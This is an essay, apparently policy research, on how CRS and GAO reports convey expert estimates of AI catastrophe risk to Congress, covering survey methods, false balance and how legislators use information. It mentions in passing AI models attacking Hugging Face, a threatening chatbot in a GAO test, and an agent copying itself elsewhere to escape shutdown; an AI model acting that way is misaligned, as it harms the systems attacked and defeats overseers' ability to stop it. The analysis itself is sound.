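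According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, many headlines reduced the survey's findings to the claim that researchers saw a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That claim is wrong because a median of 5 percent doesn't mean that researchers agree on 5 percent, and because the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median had doubled to 10 percent and the mean had risen to 18.3 percent. Across 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least a 25 percent chance.

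The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change in opinion. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and 51 percent is barely a majority. If two in every hundred researchers had answered 5 percent instead of 10, the median might have stayed at 5. The mean rose by only about two percentage points, which suggests a modest shift.

Researchers worried more often about other risks than about extinction. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Around 70 percent said the same of dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 46 percent of a very powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in a write-in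 answer. These results are compatible, because someone can give a disaster a one-in-ten chance and still think about deepfakes more often.

Harris's general papers for CRS don't discuss extinction, but their lists of concerns begin with bias or false output, so they reflect researchers' everyday worries better than that omission might suggest. They do much worse on engineered viruses, which they barely mention even though far more researchers worried about them than about misaligned AI.

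### Who answers, and who doesn't

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 survey and got 2,052 responses, a rate of 10 percent. It analyzed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the survey overstates how common the worry is.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered how large this effect could be in a January 2024 comment on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. He supposed that worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others, which would cut the share who gave a 10 percent chance from 40 percent to about 20. He thought an effect that large was implausible, partly because the invitation had presented the survey as about progress in AI, not its dangers.

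The same calculation works for the 2024 survey. Suppose that 260 of every 1,000 researchers would put the chance at 10 percent or more, and that 30 percent of them respond, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. AI Impacts would then hear from 78 worried researchers and 74 others. The worried group would supply 51 percent of the answers, despite being only 26 percent of all researchers.

Selection could also bias the results in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. AI Impacts' sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the sample is drawn from.

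Some of the missing employees are very worried. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). But Coxon didn't say how many people hold this belief, and Hubinger spoke only for himself. The newspaper's summary attributed Hubinger's figure to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changed the period to "this decade". Loose attribution can therefore overstate how common and urgent a worry is, as well as understate it.

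Open letters have a similar problem, since nobody knows how many people would have refused to sign the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*.

A poll at a public event at Harvard University shows how much self-selection can skew results. Before the event, the audience answered nearly the same extinction question as the researchers in the 2023 survey. The audience's median answer was around 50 percent, compared with the researchers' 5 percent. Differences in wording and the two years of AI progress between the two may explain some of the gap, but people who attend an event about existential risk are not typical.

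Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, has written that people underrate the surveys because they misunderstand the methods. She has an interest in defending her own work, but a low response rate is only a problem if the people who respond differ from those who don't, and nobody has shown how much they differ.

The survey's age is another weakness. Its answers were 21 months old on publication, and researchers gave them long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The newest poll, which Cybernews ran online in October 2026, had only 103 respondents. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that about 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. With so few respondents, chance alone can shift a result by ten points.

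### Different catastrophes, different numbers

Two newer studies asked experts about catastrophes of very different sizes. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a Delphi study in late 2025, in which experts rate risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The 272 participants judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 percent likely to turn catastrophic by 2030 if the world carried on as usual, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low, since losses of more than $100 billion qualified, as did more than a million deaths or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

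The participants also disagreed about priorities. When the researchers asked for their top three concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 percent chose them.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked its standing panel of experts about a much larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population (roughly 800 million people) within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 5 percent by 2100, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 0.1 percent and 2.4 percent.

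| Survey | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| MIT Delphi study, late 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, by 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 5% |

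The institute's experts gave much higher odds for smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, their median estimate was a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. Their estimates for the larger catastrophe depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The median chance by 2100 was 2 percent if progress is slow until 2030 and 10 percent if it is rapid.

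The panels also define "expert" differently. AI Impacts invites people who publish AI research. Of the 277 experts in an earlier round of the institute's panel, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). An economist may know little about training a model but a good deal about how companies and governments respond to a new danger. Congress needs both kinds of knowledge, and an agency that quotes one panel should say which kind that panel represents.

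The International AI Safety Report 2026 belongs to a series of research reviews that began with the UK government's 2024 scientific report on advanced AI. A research review is more useful for learning what experts disagree about than for counting how many hold each view.

### When "some experts warn" is true

In the 2025 report, Harris attributed the warning about a "race to the bottom" to "some experts". A CRS analyst could accurately use the same phrase to summarize the 2024 survey, writing that some experts warn of at least a one-in-ten chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similar disaster. About 760 of the 1,489 answers, or 51 percent, were that high.

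If only 5 percent of the answers had been that high, about 74 researchers would still have held the view, and the analyst could have written the same sentence about "some experts". A legislator might reasonably see 74 out of 1,489 researchers as a small minority and 760 as a reason to hold a hearing, but could not tell from the sentence which was the case.

Adding "Others consider the risk smaller" doesn't help, because that would also be true in both cases. Together, the two sentences suggest a fairly even split, which is about right if the figure is 51 percent but badly wrong if it is 5 percent.

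The analyst could fix this in one sentence: "In a December 2024 survey with a 10 percent response rate, about half of AI researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more." A legislator would then know that the researchers who responded were about evenly split, and that the figure might be wrong because so few responded.

Despite its low response rate, the survey is strong evidence that the view isn't confined to a fringe. If the true share were 5 percent, worried researchers would have to be about twenty times as likely to respond as the others to produce a result of 51 percent, and Christiano found even a threefold difference implausible. The survey isn't precise enough for Congress to determine whether the true share is 35 percent or 50.

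### Is balance an accurate description?

The agencies can fairly say that experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. The experts were divided even on a fairly narrow question. When asked how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of them said 81 percent and another quarter said 30 percent.

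Quoting only prominent people would also mislead Congress about expert opinion. Most of the institute's forecasts were far milder than the warnings from heads of AI companies about imminent superintelligence. A paper that quoted Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and the open letters, but nobody who disagreed, would have made experts look more alarmed than they were.

The agencies could also argue that survey numbers look more precise than they are. Nobody can calculate the chance of an unprecedented event from past frequencies, so these figures are judgments, and they change with the wording of the question. In 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance by 2042. Asked when AI would be able to automate every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. AI Impacts couldn't fully explain the 56-year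 gap between the answers to such similar questions.

Even the people who run surveys can misdescribe the results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. According to the forum post *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported the average answer, 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected this after a reader objected. A CRS analyst who had repeated the original description would have misinformed Congress.

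These are good reasons to explain a survey's weaknesses, but not to leave it out. CRS has already published a doubtful number with a warning, in its paper on AI agents and cyberattacks, and it could do the same with an extinction survey. Reporting one wouldn't break CRS's rule against recommendations. It would reduce the analyst's role in judging which views deserve attention, because readers could see how common each view is.

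An attributed claim is accurate if the people in question made it, as the agencies' defenders might add, but it is accurate partly because it conveys so little information. A sentence about what "proponents" think stays true as long as a few of them think it, even if the view spreads to most of the field.

Giving both sides equal space is fair on some questions but misleading on others. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Thirty-four percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one, so equal space would be close to accurate on that question. But 72 percent wanted more research on AI safety, and presenting that as an even dispute would be false balance. Researchers are split on the size of the extinction risk, but CRS's general papers do not mention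 that about half of those surveyed gave it at least a one-in-ten chance.

### Regulation against innovation

Harris's 2025 report notes in both its summary and its introduction that "other analysts" see the choice between regulation and innovation as a "false dichotomy" and prefer a mixture of targeted, flexible approaches. Harris doesn't name these analysts in either place. The section on regulation that follows still sets out the arguments of proponents and opponents, but it also notes the view that well-designed rules could help innovation.

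The criticism is fair, but it concerns how to regulate. Congress also needs to know how large the danger is, because that determines how much a precaution is worth. A rule that delays every new frontier model by a month would not be justified if the chance of a catastrophe were one in a million. The median answer of the institute's experts was one in twenty for this century. If that were right, and the delay reduced the chance even slightly, the rule could easily be justified.

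The two-sided description also leaves out people whose views on risk and policy don't fit either side. In the 2024 survey, 51 percent of researchers put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 percent or more, but only 34 percent favored slower development. If similar people answered both questions, at least 17 percent of researchers thought the risk was that high and still didn't favor slower development. Some may have thought a slowdown wouldn't work, or that the benefits justified the risk. A reader who sees the debate as regulation against innovation would probably place them on the side of innovation and assume they thought AI was safe.

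Experts can expect good results from AI and still fear a disaster. In spring 2026, 57.5 percent of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A few weeks later, the same panel gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity this century.

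The 2026 explainer includes the question of whether Congress should require testing before release. The answer depends partly on how large the danger is, but the explainer includes no survey estimate of it. The results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey had been public for two and a half years by then, and one sentence about them would have given members something to weigh against the cost of testing.

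## What do members and staff take from the reports?

Congressional offices often ask CRS and GAO for help, but there is little public evidence of what they learn from the agencies' papers on AI. Some members were worried about catastrophic risk before either agency had written much about it, so their worry came from other sources. The agencies may have more influence on what goes into a bill once a member has decided to write one.

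No published study seems to have given staffers a CRS or GAO passage about AI and measured what they concluded from it. The closest evidence comes from surveys of trust in science, experiments with ordinary readers, and experiments with state legislators.

### Requests, trust and party

CRS answered 75,000 requests in fiscal 2024, or about 140 for each of the 535 members, nearly three a week. Offices probably wouldn't ask so often if they found the answers useless. But the total covers every subject Congress deals with, and it doesn't show how many requests were about AI or whether anyone acted on the answers.

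Staffers are more likely to act on a source they trust, and trust in scientists depends heavily on party. For *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang surveyed about 3,500 people who work in and around government, including congressional staffers, lobbyists, political journalists and judges. Among Democrats, 96 percent at least partially trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, and 44 percent trusted them completely. Among Republicans, the figures were 64 percent and 10 percent. Sixty-one percent of Democrats rated the National Academies "very trustworthy" on public policy, compared with 23 percent of Republicans.

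These figures combine staffers with the other groups, and they cover scientists and scientific bodies, not CRS or GAO. An aide who distrusts the National Academies may still trust CRS, which works only for Congress. That distrust is more likely to extend to GAO, because it finds many of its outside experts through the Academies.

Furnas and colleagues also examined the scientific papers cited in 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearing documents. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science an average of 196 more times in the following two-year term.

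The parties also cite different papers. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that 31 percent of papers with at least two citations in Congress had been cited under both parties' control, compared with the 59 percent expected if party made no difference. The gap remained when they compared documents on the same issue, so the parties' different priorities explain only part of it. Overlap was especially rare in computer science, at 20 to 25 percent of the expected rate, compared with about half in economics.

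The documents in both studies date from before ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of how the parties use research on AI risk. But if Republican and Democratic offices rarely read the same research, a CRS paper that goes to all of them may be the only account of AI risk research they share, so what it omits matters more. Few offices are likely to come across the 2026 laboratory trial with novices on their own, so when Todd Kuiken left it out of CRS's paper on biosecurity, many probably never heard of it. The parties' different reading also supports CRS's caution, because CRS could no longer provide a shared account if Republicans trusted it as little as they trust the National Academies.

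### Which came first, the worry or the papers

No one seems to have published a count of how often members cite CRS and GAO papers on AI in hearings, bills and letters. Senators Markey and Peters cited GAO's Spotlight in their 2023 request letter, for example, but a citation like that can't show whether the paper changed anyone's mind. Furnas and colleagues distinguish "substantive" use, in which a paper informs a decision, from "strategic" use, in which it supports a decision already made.

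The dates suggest that some members' concern about advanced AI did not come from the reports. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in May 2023, a month before CRS published its first In Focus on generative AI. In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of frontier models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*. By then GAO had not released its first full report on generative AI, and CRS's general papers had not used the word "frontier".

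The House AI task force, which Lieu co-chaired, also endorsed regulation by sector before CRS published its fullest list of options. The endorsement came in December 2024, six months before Laurie Harris's report described that approach. An earlier paper or a private briefing could still have influenced the task force. In June 2024 Lieu told Roll Call that he and his colleagues were "still gathering data" on how to keep AI from giving out instructions for chemical or biological weapons. CRS had published Kuiken's long report on AI and biology the year before, so either Lieu's group hadn't used it or they hadn't found the answer in it. The second explanation is plausible because Kuiken wrote mostly about whether the danger from chatbots was real, while Lieu wanted to know how to prevent it.

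Members also learned about AI from briefings organized by their colleagues. Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, spent months arranging sessions with dozens of executives, advocates and experts, and in May 2024 released a bipartisan road map for legislation. According to Roll Call, the road map and the material released with it mentioned existential risk once, saying that some people at one briefing were "quite concerned" that AI could do serious damage and that others were more optimistic. CRS uses much the same wording, giving two positions without indicating how many people hold each. Senators who had heard the experts in person wrote this summary, so CRS's neutrality rules can't be the only cause of vague two-sided summaries.

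### Two opposing experts and an exact count

In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016), a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, tested how such summaries affect readers, starting with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had given a film positive, mixed and negative reviews, then estimated its overall score from 0 to 100. Half the films were good and liked by most critics, and half were mediocre and divided them. Some participants also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, each labelled as such.

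Everyone had the counts, so the excerpts should have made no difference, but people who read them distinguished less sharply between the good films and the mediocre ones. The effect was modest in the first two versions of the experiment (0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations) and larger when participants had to rate each excerpt before estimating the score (0.59). The difference in raw scores was small. In the first version, people who read the excerpts gave the good films an average of 88.4, compared with 90.0 from everyone else. Their general impression changed much more. In the third version, they thought the critics agreed with one another less, by roughly a full standard deviation.

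Koehler's next experiment, on economics, showed each of 393 participants what share of a panel of leading economists agreed with a statement, disagreed or were uncertain. In the panel, 93 percent agreed that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel economy rules for cars, and 2 percent disagreed. On another statement, 38 percent agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to get a job, and 36 percent disagreed. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side.

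The paired comments made people see less agreement among economists on issues where nearly all economists agreed, but made little difference where economists were split. On the high-consensus issues, the comments also made people less likely to say that economists agreed enough to guide government policy. These effects were small, accounting for about 2 or 3 percent of the variation in answers that nothing else in the analysis explained.

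The order of the comments may matter too, and any passage in a CRS paper that presents two sides has to put one of them first. Participants were more willing to base policy on the economists' views when the comment that agreed with the statement came first (3.25 versus 2.87 on a five-point scale). This was the only one of several tests of order that found an effect, so the result could be due to chance.

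Koehler recruited American adults online and paid them 25 cents each. A staffer who covers technology policy has more practice with competing claims and more reason to get them right, but may be reading in a hurry. The effect could be larger for readers of CRS's general papers, because they usually don't have the exact count that Koehler's participants could use to correct their impressions. On the other hand, CRS tends to attribute positions to "proponents" and "opponents" instead of quoting people, and this is probably less memorable than a quotation.

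Koehler's result also implies that false balance can do only limited harm on the question of extinction. AI researchers in the 2024 survey were about evenly divided over whether the chance of extinction was at least 10 percent, and Koehler's paired comments had little effect on issues where experts were divided. False balance can do more harm where researchers mostly agree. For example, 72 percent of them said AI safety deserves more research, though that is still below the 86 and 93 percent agreement on Koehler's high-consensus issues.

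### Stating where the weight lies

An obvious remedy is to tell readers which view most experts hold. Imundo (2021), working with the psychologist David Rapp, tested this on climate change in three experiments. People who read a contrarian view thought experts agreed less, even when a climate scientist's view appeared beside it. According to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), this happened whatever the source of the contrarian view. But people who then read a statement of the broad expert consensus did not show this drop, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the scientific evidence.

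This result is compatible with Koehler's because the two experiments made different comparisons. Koehler compared a count of experts alone with a count and a pair of comments, and found that the comments somewhat distorted participants' view of expert opinion even though they had the exact numbers. Imundo compared contrarian views with and without a statement of consensus, and found that the statement helped. An analyst can apply both results by stating the proportion of experts on each side and leaving out paired quotations that add nothing to it.

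Another possible remedy is to represent each side in proportion to its support. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested this with 887 participants, nearly all students at German universities. They read about an invented disease and its vaccine, then watched a mock television debate between the vaccine's opponents and defenders. Some debates had three guests on each side, while others had five defenders and one opponent.

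The debate made viewers less willing to get vaccinated, and the researchers found no clear sign that outnumbering the opponent reduced the damage, even when all five defenders spoke. About four in five participants in the two larger experiments correctly recalled the number of defenders, so most had noticed the imbalance. A short explanation of false balance before the debate worked better. It slightly reduced the damage to people's intention to get vaccinated in both experiments that tested it, but clearly protected their general attitude to the vaccine in only one.

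This suggests that CRS would convey the division of opinion poorly by naming five worried researchers and one who isn't worried. A sentence stating how opinion is divided would be shorter and more likely to work. But both sets of experiments used subjects on which the evidence strongly favors one side, so the researchers could treat any movement away from that side as damage. Nobody can score answers about AI extinction that way. A statement about expert opinion on that question would only tell a staffer that the field is divided, which is still useful to someone who assumed that the worried researchers were a fringe.

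### What readers make of "likely" and "may"

Readers can also misinterpret words for probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, defines such words numerically, so that "very likely" means a chance of at least 90 percent. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries what numbers they thought the panel's sentences conveyed. People's answers were generally closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. Their answers were closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the word.

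GAO's usual words for AI risk, "may" and "could", are vaguer still, because they have no agreed numerical meaning. One reader could take "may pose risks to national security" to mean a one-in-a-hundred chance and another a better-than-even chance, and GAO could not say that either had misread it. The IPCC research also suggests that vague wording can make a danger seem larger as well as smaller. If readers interpret every estimate as closer to 50 percent than the analyst intended, they will think a risk described as "unlikely" is more probable than the analyst does.

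The participants in that research were members of the public, not congressional aides. Aides might be better at reading official prose, but even an experienced aide can't know what a word means if its author never decided. Printing a number beside the word is an easy remedy where a number exists, but no number exists for many dangers from AI.

### Experiments on legislators

Few researchers have been able to run experiments on lawmakers. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, ran one in a state legislature, randomly assigning which legislators received policy research on which pending proposals. Legislators who seek out research on a bill may already support it, so without random assignment their support could be mistaken for an effect of the research.

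In an interview on the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer described working for a caucus in a Southern state and meeting about 75 legislators. The center presents the findings as an optimistic account of lawmakers, who take cues from their best-informed colleagues. If those colleagues learn something new, others may follow them without reading anything. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) examined this cue-taking alongside staff briefings and group discussion. On AI, a well-informed member such as Lieu could therefore spread the contents of a CRS paper to many people who never opened it, or could equally spread a different view that he got from researchers he knows.

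*Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, in which a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than professional lobbyists or a passionate public advocate did. This is the best evidence that an agency can change what lawmakers do without taking sides, and perhaps that its neutrality is the reason it can. However, the experiments compared particular people making particular cases, so some of the difference could come from the person or the bill.

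Other experiments have tested whether legislators want to know what their constituents think. In 2008, researchers polled 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals and gave a random half of the state's legislators the results by district. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote as their constituents wished. But *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla 2018) found that most state legislators did not care about learning public opinion. One explanation is that legislators will use information they are given but won't look for it, as someone must to find a CRS paper on a website.

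These results transfer only partly to Congress. A member of Congress has more aides and hears from more lobbyists than most state legislators, so one more briefing should matter less. The experiments also mostly tested personal contact or research on a specific bill, so they are closer to CRS's confidential briefings and memoranda than to its published papers on AI, which cover the whole field and go to everyone. Finally, the experiments measured positions on pending proposals, and a legislator might well follow a neutral staffer's advice on the wording of a data privacy bill without becoming more or less worried about AI.

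### What alarmed Congress in September 2026

Members' concern about catastrophic risk rose sharply in September 2026 because of events unrelated to CRS or GAO. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, quit Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. By then, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

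*Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a *Wall Street Journal* article that appeared in *Hindustan Times*, describes dozens of lawmakers from both parties promoting proposals to regulate AI models. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a new regulatory agency like those for nuclear energy and airplanes. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said "this is scary stuff" on a daytime talk show.

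Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, told the *Journal* that this was "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher". He gave no evidence for "most", and some members had certainly heard from researchers before. Many had attended Schumer's briefings, and in April 2026 academics and executives had met members of a House Oversight subcommittee. The Associated Press reported that Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked at that meeting whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, a panelist who founded a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill us but that the government should seriously fund safety research.

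But a subcommittee meeting reaches only a few of the 535 members, while Coxon's warning went viral and reached many of them in the same week. Silverman's remark also fits Harris's papers for CRS, which name the prominent people who gave two of their gravest warnings only in footnotes.

Members who wanted to know more mostly asked for briefings and meetings. Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, China's access to chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, invited colleagues to a private briefing on AI risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted Congress to meet with AI executives. Neither of the news stories about these requests mentions a CRS or GAO paper. That is weak evidence that nobody read one, since reporters rarely write about background reading, but it does suggest that members didn't think the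 existing papers were enough.

The reports barely discussed the subject of the alarm, so they could hardly have caused it. For the same reason, the events of September can't show whether Congress would ignore a clear report on the subject. The reaction to GAO's chatbot test two months later suggests that a report with a dramatic demonstration can attract attention quickly, although the senator who promised hearings had requested the test herself.

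It is also hard to tell how much each event contributed to the alarm. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, but the outcry in Congress came after Coxon resigned. Members may have responded more to a person's warning than to a technical incident. But they were also away for much of August, and by September both parties were preparing for the midterm elections, so either of these could also explain the timing.

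A warning from an individual is easier to attack than a CRS paper. Cruz and David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, shared posts questioning whether Coxon was coordinating with nonprofits that donate to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. According to the Hindustan Times version of the article, Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports President Trump's AI agenda, dismissed the calls for regulation as "naked political activism". CRS exists partly to avoid this problem. If its analysts had already told both parties how common such fears were among researchers, members would have had less reason to argue about Coxon's motives.

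Companies have also competed for members' attention for years. IBM and its subsidiaries spent $5.6 million in 2023 lobbying Congress on subjects that included AI, and in 2024 up to 100 of its executives traveled to Washington in one week to discuss AI legislation, according to Roll Call. At one of Schumer's briefings, an IBM executive told participants that AI was not an existential risk and that the country didn't need a licensing system. CRS, by comparison, had one analyst writing its general introductions to AI. *Limits of Lobbying* suggests that a neutral adviser may be more persuasive than a lobbyist in a single meeting, but lobbyists hold so many more meetings that they may still have more influence overall.

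### Concern and drafting

CRS and GAO may matter more once a member is concerned. By mid-September senators were working on a bipartisan bill that would require companies to test for catastrophic dangers and report them, but they had published no text. Their aides would have to decide which models the bill covered, which agency would review the tests and what would happen to a model that failed. CRS's papers deal with at least the first of these by describing computing thresholds and the cyber tests in Trump's order, which an aide with a week to write a bill would find more useful than another warning.

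GAO also helps with drafting, since its technical assistance to Congress can include comments on a bill. The experiments with state legislators are consistent with this account, because they showed that neutral information can affect lawmakers' positions on particular proposals.

Members evidently find some policy options outside the reports. Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence and a pause in the development of advanced systems, but neither idea appears in CRS's 2025 report on regulation or its 2026 explainer. Khanna's proposed agency resembles the licensing body that Altman suggested in 2023, which Harris described, but Khanna could have learned of that idea from Altman's testimony or from the senators who proposed something similar. Most of the evidence that would settle how much the agencies influence drafting is in confidential requests, memoranda and comments on draft bills, so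 their influence is easy to miss or exaggerate.

If the reports mainly influence how bills are drafted, their definitions and the options they leave out matter more than the tone of their warnings. Lieu co-sponsors a House bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. An aide who drafted such a rule with the threatening chatbot GAO describes in mind might cover only the developer's own servers and miss an agent that had copied itself to someone else's.
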